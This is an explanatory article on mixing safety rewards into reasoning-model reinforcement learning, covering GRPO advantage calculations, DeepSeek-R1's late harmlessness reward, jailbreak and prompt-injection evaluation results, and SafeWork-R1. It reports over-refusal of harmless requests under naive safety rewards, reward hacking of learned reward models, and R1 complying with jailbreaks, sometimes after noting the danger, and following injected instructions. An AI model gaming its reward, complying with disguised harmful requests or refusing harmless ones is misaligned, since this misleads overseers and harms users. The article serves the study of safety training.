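# Safety rewards mixed into large-scale reasoning reinforcement learning

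## How reasoning models are trained and where a safety reward can enter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it gives a final answer. Developers build these models mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and science, a program checks each answer, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. People also ask these models for help with fraud, weapons and stalking, so developers train them to handle harmful requests safely. Some do this within the same reinforcement learning, by adding a reward for safe behaviour to the reward for correct answers. The effect of the safety reward on both safety and reasoning depends on how training uses scores to change the model and where in the process the developer adds the reward.

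### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining. This stage takes a network with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and adjusts them to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or to decline dangerous ones.

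Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most recipes. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. This works quickly, but the examples limit what the model can learn. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, also states that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to imitate.

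In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from examples. Each response gets a score, and training raises the probability of responses like the ones that scored well. For qualities such as helpfulness, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that the developer trains on pairs of responses to give the higher score to the one people preferred. The network can then score any response without a person. Mathematics and code allow a firmer score, called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a box, where a simple program could compare it with the known solution, and a compiler ran its code against a set of tests.

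DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning problems because it had observed that long reinforcement learning against a reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A reward model is a neural network that makes errors, and longer training gives the model being trained more chances to find and exploit them.

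### Why a harmful request has no answer key

When a user asks how to steal wallets, there is no known solution to compare the response with. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) argues that a maths problem usually has one correct answer and few routes to it, while safety means avoiding harmful responses, which a great many responses do. A careful refusal avoids harm, but so does an empty or irrelevant response.

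That abundance causes trouble in training. In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained a small model with a safety reward on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. The reward did not encourage the model to keep reasoning, because a stock refusal requires no reasoning. In mathematics, by contrast, the same kind of training tends to produce longer reasoning as performance improves.

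One way to make safety easier to check is to use prompts already labeled harmful or benign. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards the model for refusing the harmful prompts and answering the benign ones. A program can compare each response with its label, but it checks only whether the model refused. The method doesn't account for requests that deserve a partial answer, and any mistake in the labels produces a mistaken reward.

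More often, a developer uses either a harmlessness reward, which is a reward model's score for how safe a response is, or a rule-based safety reward, for which a language model grades the response against written criteria one at a time. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based reward. One language model writes guidelines for each harmful prompt, such as a list of the dangerous content that a response might contain, and another grades the response against them. The paper calls the resulting rewards verifiable, which is a loose use of the word because the grade is still a model's judgment. Good guidelines probably make the grader harder to exploit, but DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking still applies.

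### Group relative policy optimization

Whatever its source, a score has to become a change in the weights. The method that most published reasoning work uses is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Older methods train an extra network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response will do, so that training can tell a surprisingly good response from an ordinary one. GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison. It samples several answers to the same prompt (DeepSeek used 16), scores each of them, and computes for each answer an advantage:

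A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. The algorithm limits the size of each change, and many versions also penalize drifting far from an earlier copy of the model.

In the wallet example, suppose the model samples four answers. Two decline and explain why, and each gets a safety reward of 1. The other two, which describe how to distract a victim, get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the safe answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the unsafe ones −1. The update makes the safe answers somewhat more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in the chain of thought. If the reward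 depends only on the final answer, a refusal that follows an alarming chain of thought reinforces that reasoning too. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by scoring the reasoning and the answer separately, with a higher reward when the model recognises the harmful intent early.

Other sets of scores give quite different results:

| Rewards for four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
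|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.91, 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.005, +0.005, −0.005, −0.005 |

When all four answers score alike, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, all G answers in a group score alike with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a set of about 215,000 maths problems with known solve rates, this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, discards such groups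 and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.

Under the same formula, a group of eight answers that are all safe contributes nothing to training. A model that already answers a harmful request safely 95% of the time will produce such a group about two times in three. Plainly harmful requests therefore stop being useful quite early, and developers have to look for prompts that the model still answers unsafely. Kim and colleagues found some by attacking their own partly trained model. Sun and colleagues scored their prompts in advance and removed the ones that the model already handled.

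The last row of the table shows a different problem. The scores differ by one hundredth, which could easily be noise in a reward model, yet the advantages are the same as for two safe answers and two dangerous ones, because dividing by the standard deviation has enlarged the difference two hundred times. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that if each score is a true value plus noise, and the true values in a group are close together, the division mostly magnifies the noise. In the paper's experiments, removing the division in a run with reward-model scores raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with clean 0 or 1 rewards.

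Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that, even with clean rewards, dividing by a group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group of eight with one success has about 66% as much influence as an evenly split group if the trainer divides, and about 44% if it doesn't. Several developers have since changed this step. Wang and colleagues report that the open model OLMo 3 drops the division, while Mistral's Magistral uses the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts instead of a single group's.

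The noisy case is more relevant to safety rewards, since safety scores often come from a classifier that outputs a probability. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* uses such probabilities directly. Kim and colleagues give the full reward to any answer with a harm score below 0.1. They did this to leave the model room to explore, and it also removes meaningless score differences between safe answers.

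### Before, during or after reasoning training

A developer can train safety at three points relative to reasoning training. One option is to fine-tune an ordinary chat model to refuse harmful requests before running reinforcement learning on maths and code. The reinforcement learning could then erode the safety training, although *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that training with verifiable rewards leaves the safety behaviour intact.

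Safety training can also run during reasoning training. Sun and colleagues mix safety problems, reasoning problems and ordinary benign requests in the same batches, apply a different reward to each kind, and update the model once for all of them.

The safety reward can also come after reasoning training. *Beyond SFT* (2025) takes a finished 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and applies reinforcement learning for safety. DeepSeek-R1's training was close to this, as it added the harmlessness reward only in the last 400 steps of the final round. Training general behaviour after reasoning is also common. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a first stage on maths, code and visual reasoning, followed by a second in which a language model grades general conversation against rubrics.

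Some people doubt that a short round of safety training at the end can control abilities that earlier training built. It may change what the model usually says but leave those abilities, and whatever steers them, largely unchanged. Applying the safety reward earlier in reinforcement learning addresses only part of this concern, because models seem to have some reasoning ability before reinforcement learning begins. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that every base model it tested could already solve some maths problems, and DeepSeek concluded that much of the potential for reasoning was already in its pretrained model.

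### Mixing across prompts and within a prompt

When safety and reasoning share a training run, the developer has to decide which answers get which reward. In mixing across prompts, the type of prompt determines the reward. The answer to a maths problem is checked for correctness, the answer to a harmful request is scored for safety, and no answer gets both rewards. DeepSeek sorted its general prompts this way, putting each into either a safety set or a helpfulness set. Kim and colleagues similarly used a moderation service to score answers to harmful prompts and a general reward model to score answers to harmless ones. They found that this gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using a single preference reward for every prompt.

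When safety and maths rewards are mixed across prompts, the developer doesn't need to weight one against the other under GRPO, because the method compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Multiplying every safety reward by ten would also multiply the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, leaving the advantages unchanged. The balance depends on the share of prompts of each kind, so Kim and colleagues trained separate models with harmful prompts making up from 10% to 90% of the mixture.

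The objectives still meet in the weights, which they share. Sun and colleagues give a simple account of how one can damage the other. Each objective produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would improve it. Call the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r. For a small step of size η, the reasoning performance that the safety part of the update costs is approximately

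−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two lists broadly agree and negative when they conflict. If they agree, the safety update helps reasoning a little or at least does no harm. If they conflict, reasoning pays. Sun and colleagues' remedy is to subtract from the safety gradient exactly the part that points against the reasoning gradient. The guarantee is narrower than it sounds, since it holds for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning problem in the batch. An ability that the batch does not sample has no such protection.

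Mixing within a prompt means that each answer gets several scores, such as one for safety and one for helpfulness, which the trainer combines. The objectives then compete directly, and if the trainer simply adds the scores, helpfulness can cancel out safety. For example, if the model gives two answers to the wallet request, a flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while a full set of instructions scores 0 and 1. The totals are equal, so both advantages are zero and training does not favor the refusal.

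Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe a milder version of the fault. With two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so training cannot distinguish an answer that meets one goal from an answer that meets both. Their fix is to normalise each reward separately and add the results afterwards, which doubles the advantage of the answer that meets both goals. They tested it on tool use, maths and code, with limits on format and length, and it did better than plain GRPO on all three. It would not rescue the wallet example, though. When one reward is the exact opposite of the other, the separately normalised scores cancel as well. (Liu and colleagues give a three-answer group of this kind as a case where their method keeps a signal, but with equal weights the sum there is zero too.)

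Giving safety a larger weight breaks the tie, but Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, the model tends to pursue the easier one almost regardless of the weights. In a weighted sum, high scores on other goals can also outweigh a safety violation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, notes that a response that breaks a safety rule can end up with a positive advantage this way even when the scores are normalised separately. A condition is stricter than a weight. The trainer counts the helpfulness score only when the safety score passes a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so the instructions for stealing wallets get no reward for helpfulness, however useful they are.

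Training runs often do both kinds of mixing at once. Sun and colleagues keep harmful requests separate from maths problems, but they reward each answer to a harmful request with a weighted sum of four scores. These measure whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers constructive advice.

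### What evaluators measure

The simplest measure of safety is the unsafe-response rate, the share of a model's responses to harmful requests that a classifier or a person judges harmful. Jailbreak success is the same measure when the requests are wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model break its safety rules. Kim and colleagues, for example, used four attacks to try to elicit the 400 harmful behaviours in the HarmBench benchmark. Two of the attacks need access to the model's weights, and the other two need only its responses. Papers often report the share of attacks that fail instead, so a high number can mean either a safe or an unsafe model, depending on the table.

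A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on both measures, so a drop in unsafe responses may only mean that the model refuses more often. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, usually with prompts that only look dangerous. Kim and colleagues used the safe half of a test called XSTest for this.

Whether a model counts as safe also depends on which part of its output the evaluators read. Kim and colleagues judged only the text after the chain of thought. Sun and colleagues want the reasoning to be free of harmful content as well. If a model works through a dangerous recipe in its reasoning and then declines to share it, Kim and colleagues would count it as safe and Sun and colleagues would not.

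Reasoning accuracy is the easiest to score because each problem has a known answer. A common choice is AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems with whole-number answers from an American high-school math competition. *Beyond SFT* pairs it with a safety benchmark called AIR-Bench. Researchers call a drop in reasoning accuracy after safety training the safety tax. Each AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points, so a small tax measured on AIME alone is hard to distinguish from chance unless evaluators sample many answers to each problem.

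## DeepSeek-R1 and its harmlessness reward in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with weights anyone can download. It is one of the few large reasoning models whose developer has described the safety reward in any detail. Some of that detail came later, in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), which *Nature* published in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added information about the training data and the model's safety in response to the reviewers.

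### From R1-Zero to R1

R1 and its earlier versions all start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had already turned this base into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used V3 to judge and rewrite responses while building R1, and later compared the two models' safety.

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded only correct answers in the required format, and nothing in the training concerned safety. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the model's reasoning was hard to read because it sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at ordinary tasks such as writing.

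R1 was a second attempt with more stages, and DeepSeek calls the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. For Dev1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, first-person style. These examples began as solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

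Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then turned Dev1 into Dev2. This round added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

DeepSeek trained Dev3 from the base model rather than from Dev2. It had Dev2 write solutions to a large set of problems, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of them. It added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of which came from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek does not list refusals among these examples, but V3's data may well have contained some. If so, Dev3 had some safety training before it was trained with any safety reward.

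A second round of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general prompts, turned Dev3 into R1. This round included the harmlessness reward.

### Two reward models

DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It collected 66,000 pairs of responses for the helpfulness model and had V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. It kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the winners and losers similar in length overall, because a reward model can otherwise learn to prefer long answers.

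The safety model learned from single responses. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and labeled each response safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. This suits the subject better than pairs would. If two responses both explain how to build a bomb, one of them still has to win the comparison, whereas separate labels let the reward model give both a low score. (The supplement is not quite consistent here. Another passage describes both reward models as trained on ranked responses.)

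The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores the chain of thought as well, so it can penalize a refusal if the reasoning before it contains a plan for stealing wallets. OpenAI made the opposite choice for its o-series.

For the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek prepared 12,000 harmlessness prompts, 66,000 helpfulness prompts, and more than 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic.

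### One reward for each general prompt

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for the final round in three equations, numbered 8 to 10:

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language (8)

Reward_reasoning = Reward_rule (9)

Reward_general = Reward_reward_model + Reward_format (10)

Reward_rule is the automatic check for a correct answer in the right format, also used to train R1-Zero. Reward_format is the format check alone, and Reward_reward_model is the score from one of the two reward models.

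Equation 8 looks as if every answer earned a reward for reasoning and another for general behaviour. It describes a whole batch, however. DeepSeek mixes its rewards across prompts, so each answer gets only the terms that go with its kind of prompt:

| Prompt | What the answer is scored on |
|---|---|
| A competition maths problem | Correctness, format, language |
| A request for a short poem | Helpfulness, format, language |
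| A request for help stealing wallets | Safety, format, language |

Usefulness therefore does not affect the reward for an answer to the wallet request, whether the answer is dangerous or harmless. If the safety model rates a curt refusal and a thoughtful one as equally safe, training does not favor the thoughtful one. Borderline requests are a problem for this design, because a chemistry question that DeepSeek filed under helpfulness gets no safety score, however the model answers it.

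DeepSeek adds the language reward to every answer, so it is an exception to the separation. Suppose the model gives 16 equally safe answers to the wallet request, and one of them loses 0.05 of the language reward because its reasoning contains a few Chinese words. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the others gets about +0.26. The update would then depend only on language, although the prompt was meant to teach safety. In practice the safety scores would also differ slightly, so language would not determine the whole update.

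### Why the preference rewards came so late

The final round lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek trained only on reasoning problems with automatic checks. For the last 400, it added the general prompts and both reward models.

The paper gives reward hacking as the reason, the same concern that kept reward models out of its training on reasoning problems. The supplement includes a graph of reward hacking, in which the helpfulness reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines.

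The graph is about the helpfulness reward. DeepSeek published nothing similar for the safety reward, so there is no direct evidence that the model was hacking it or that optimizing for it hurt programming. The safety reward model presumably has exploitable errors too, so the same caution was reasonable. The graph is evidence that preference training can reduce reasoning ability, but it doesn't measure the safety tax.

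Where DeepSeek had no reliable reward, it relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. It hopes that more robust reward models will make this approach unnecessary.

The last 400 steps were a small amount of training compared with R1-Zero's, which used about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. DeepSeek says that the final round kept most of the earlier settings. If the batch size was one of them, the last 400 steps used 12,800 questions, counting repeats, and about 205,000 answers.

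Only some of the 12,800 prompts drawn in the last 400 steps would have been harmlessness prompts, and DeepSeek does not report how many. If it drew from each set in proportion to its size, the safety reward would have applied to about 950 draws, less than a tenth of the 12,000 harmlessness prompts available. If those steps used general prompts alone, the number would be closer to 2,000. Either way, the safety reward was a small part of R1's training.

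### Reasoning ability from Dev3 to R1

DeepSeek tested every version on the same benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions; CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad; and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use a language model to judge responses to general prompts.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
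| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Every score in the table rises from Dev3 to R1. Guo and colleagues mark R1's results on Codeforces and LiveCodeBench as statistically significant, but not its AIME gain of 1.7 points, which is about half a problem. Among the other benchmarks DeepSeek reports, only the score on C-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, falls by more than a fraction of a point, from 66.9 to 63.7. More frequent refusals could have lowered this score, but so could other changes in the same round.

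These figures rule out a large net loss of reasoning ability over the final round, but a safety tax is still possible, because gains from the round's first 1,300 steps of pure reasoning training could have hidden a later loss. For example, the table would be the same if the Codeforces rating had reached 2100 by step 1,300 and the preference rewards had then lowered it to 2029. Measuring the tax would require a score from step 1,300 and a second run of the last 400 steps without the safety reward, and DeepSeek published neither. The score from step 1,300 alone would not isolate the effect of the safety reward, because the helpfulness reward was added at the same time, with more than five times as many prompts.

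The helpfulness reward probably explains most of the jump on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format when V3 judged the response pairs for the helpfulness reward model, so R1 was trained towards criteria similar to that benchmark's.

R1-Zero, which had no safety training, scores higher than R1 on GPQA and CNMO. The drop came at Dev1, before DeepSeek added the safety reward, so comparing only R1-Zero and R1 could lead someone to blame the reward by mistake. At Dev1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable reasoning, and later stages recovered only part of the loss. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of that set.

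DeepSeek ran a controlled test of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readable output. The same experiment with the safety reward would have shown whether that reward lowers performance, at least for a small model.

### Safety compared with V3

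DeepSeek's main safety test has 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 kinds of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or rejected, where "rejected" means a refusal with no useful warning. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined these questions with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232. It also ran public benchmarks, including HarmBench.

DeepSeek's own chat service has an external filter, which the downloadable weights lack. The table gives results with and without it:

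| Test | V3 | R1 | V3 with filter | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, unsafe | 17.6% | 25.2% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Direct questions, rejected | 8.1% | 5.6% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| Jailbreaks, unsafe | 36.4% | 85.9% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Jailbreaks, rejected | 8.9% | 1.9% | 46.5% | 87.3% |
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 67.0 | 35.0 | 96.0 | 89.3 |

Without the filter, R1 is less safe than V3 on all three tests, and the difference under jailbreaks is very large. On direct questions, the gap comes mostly from two categories. R1 gave unsafe responses to 28.9% of questions about illegal activity, compared with 17.3% for V3, and to 32.5% of questions about harming people, compared with 17.5%. The two models were about equal on discrimination. In its commentary, DeepSeek praises R1's handling of illegal activity, which fits only the results with the filter.

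R1 scored 32 points below V3 on HarmBench. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on the benchmark's copyright questions, for instance by supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request, which most people would consider less serious than helping someone make a bomb. R1's score also rises from 35.0 to 58.0 when the chain of thought is hidden from the grader, so text in the reasoning accounts for 23 of the 32 points. The harmlessness reward was supposed to cover the reasoning too, and this result suggests it was less effective there than intended.

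R1 and V3 scored within about two points of each other on the remaining five public benchmarks. Without the filter, R1 scored 74.2% and V3 75.3% on a version of DeepSeek's own test translated into 50 languages.

DeepSeek concludes that R1's own safety is moderate and comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is fair for direct questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time, but under jailbreaks its rate was 30.4%, far below R1's 85.9%. Part of that difference may be due to OpenAI's external filters, which DeepSeek could not switch off. The filters may also have affected the results for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which gave unsafe responses to only 12.1% of the jailbreaks and rejected 79.8%.

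R1 and V3 share a base model and some fine-tuning data, but DeepSeek otherwise trained them separately. The gap between them is therefore not necessarily damage from reasoning training that the harmlessness reward was too weak to repair. V3 may have had more safety training. R1 also writes far more text, which gives it more chances to say something harmful.

DeepSeek also did not publish safety scores for Dev3, so R1's final figures cannot show whether the harmlessness reward cut unsafe responses by half or had almost no effect.

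### What the filter does

The filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and V3 decides whether the service should retract the response.

The service's filter reduces R1's unsafe responses under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, a much larger change than one could expect from a few hundred steps of training. But it also rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts, so only about 8% received a response that was both safe and informative. With the same filter, V3 gave safe and informative responses to about 51%, because it more often produced something the filter could let through.

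DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar filter. Someone who downloads the weights to misuse them will not build one, so the figures without the filter apply in that case.

### Independent tests

Researchers began testing R1 within days of its release. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 produced about ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. Then a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts, and R1 blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported. The prompts came from HarmBench, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). The sample is small: even if the prompts were typical, a model that blocked 5% of such prompts would block none of 50 about one time in 13.

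Both results show that R1 was less safe than its American competitors, but they say little about reasoning training, because the competitors differ from R1 in almost everything. A comparison with V3 is more informative despite its faults. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, made one, and the results do not all point the same way. The table converts their figures to the share of unsafe outcomes, so that they can stand next to DeepSeek's own:

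| Test, without the filter | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, direct questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AIR-Bench | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, jailbreaks | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, help with cyberattacks | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, running malicious code | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, prompt injection | 34.3% | 40.2% |

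(In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing for someone else.)

R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, which covers a broad range of company policies and government regulations. It was also safer under the jailbreaks that Zhou and colleagues took from a public dataset, whereas DeepSeek found V3 safer under its jailbreak templates. The results differ mostly for V3, which scored 84.6% in Zhou and colleagues' study and 36.4% in DeepSeek's (lower is safer). R1's scores were fairly close, at 73.9% and 85.9% respectively. V3's training may have covered attacks like DeepSeek's templates, which could explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

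R1 did worse than V3 on the tests involving cyberattacks and code. Zhou and colleagues suggest that R1 has particular trouble with complex tasks and settings. The harmlessness reward may not have covered such cases, since DeepSeek describes its safety training in terms of prompts and responses, without mentioning agents or tools.

The same study contains a cleaner comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on the 800,000 examples it used for Dev3. It applied no reinforcement learning afterwards, so this model never received a harmlessness reward. The rate of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AIR-Bench and from 70.4% to 43.2% on the malicious-code test. Successful prompt injections rose from 25.1% to 39.0%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved slightly, although Zhou and colleagues write that safety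 got worse on every test. Fine-tuning on long reasoning thus seems to have weakened Llama's safety training. Dev3 learned from the same examples but started from a base model that had no safety training, so the result does not apply directly to R1.

Zhou and colleagues also examined R1's chains of thought. R1 usually refused if it had considered the risk there and judged the request unsafe, and otherwise it complied. Under jailbreaks, it sometimes never considered safety, sometimes misjudged the disguised request as acceptable, and sometimes noted the danger but complied anyway. The reasoning was less safe than the answers on all four tests where they compared the two. When asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, R1 discussed phishing and attacks on suppliers in its reasoning before noting that this was illegal and refusing, so a user who can see the chain of thought gets the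 ideas despite the refusal.

Unsafe answers from R1 also tend to be more useful to an attacker. In simulated phishing conversations, a language model rated R1's persuasion at 3.78 out of 5 and V3's at 2.58. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* notes the excessive detail in many of R1's unsafe responses. DeepSeek acknowledges in its ethics statement that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable. A simple unsafe-response rate doesn't measure how useful an unsafe answer is, since it counts a vague answer and a practical one equally.

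*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and called R1's weaknesses unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. The 400 steps of harmlessness reward that DeepSeek later documented are consistent with that lack of extensive training. The study also found that jailbreaks written by R1 worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta.

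DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and test results for this version, R1-0528, depend heavily on the choice of attack. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared it with a March update of V3. Direct requests succeeded in 30.0% of attempts against R1-0528 and 30.8% against V3, but jailbreaks succeeded in 39.6% against R1-0528 and 66.7% against V3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a much worse result for R1-0528 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

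The center's 94% figure is not far from the 85.9% that DeepSeek measured on the original R1, although the announcement of the center's results is openly patriotic and includes a cabinet secretary's declaration that American AI dominates. The center ran downloaded weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its tests did not include DeepSeek's filter. DeepSeek's later models also remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request but that 98–100% of jailbreak attempts succeeded.

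## Training runs that put safety and reasoning into one stage

DeepSeek applied R1's safety reward only in the last 400 steps of training. Other developers have trained safety alongside reasoning for longer, and by the end of 2025 DeepSeek had also merged its reasoning and alignment training. The usual argument for combining them is that a network trained on one task and then another tends to lose part of the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If every batch contains both tasks, each update is based on both.

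Even when safety and reasoning rewards are mixed, isolating the effect of the safety reward still requires a second run without that reward, as with R1.

### The stages of SafeWork-R1

*SafeWork-R1* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a 72-billion-parameter reasoning model that takes both text and images. The lab built it from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It aimed to follow what it calls the AI-45° Law, a recommendation that safety and capability rise together, along the diagonal of a graph of safety against capability. *R²AI* (2025) explains that short departures from the diagonal are tolerable, but a model that stays below it becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe, and one that stays above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

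Training had four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought, many of them from stronger models.
2. Reinforcement learning, first on general ability alone and then on safety, values and general ability together.
3. More reinforcement learning on the same mixture, with an added preference for short reasoning.
4. Reinforcement learning on web search, in which the model also learns to report how confident it is.

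SafeWork-R1 therefore started with reasoning, as R1 did, but then trained on safety and general tasks together for the rest of the second stage and all of the third. The lab chose this order because it had observed that models trained for safety tend to become less safe when later trained on complex tasks. It also believes that general training helps safety later, because more capable models understand risky requests better. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper does not compare different orders.

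### Three verifiers and a weighted reward

The lab trained three networks to score answers. It calls them verifiers, but they are reward models and so open to reward hacking.

The safety verifier is a 7-billion-parameter model that the lab fine-tuned on responses human annotators had sorted into six categories, including "unsafe", "safe with warning" and "unnecessary refusal". The lab added 20,000 harmless questions, answered both properly and with refusals, to teach the verifier to penalize unnecessary refusals. The verifier was right 94.0% of the time on WildGuardTest, a public test, and 85.7% of the time on the lab's own, harder test, where the next best model, GPT-4.1, scored 77.9%.

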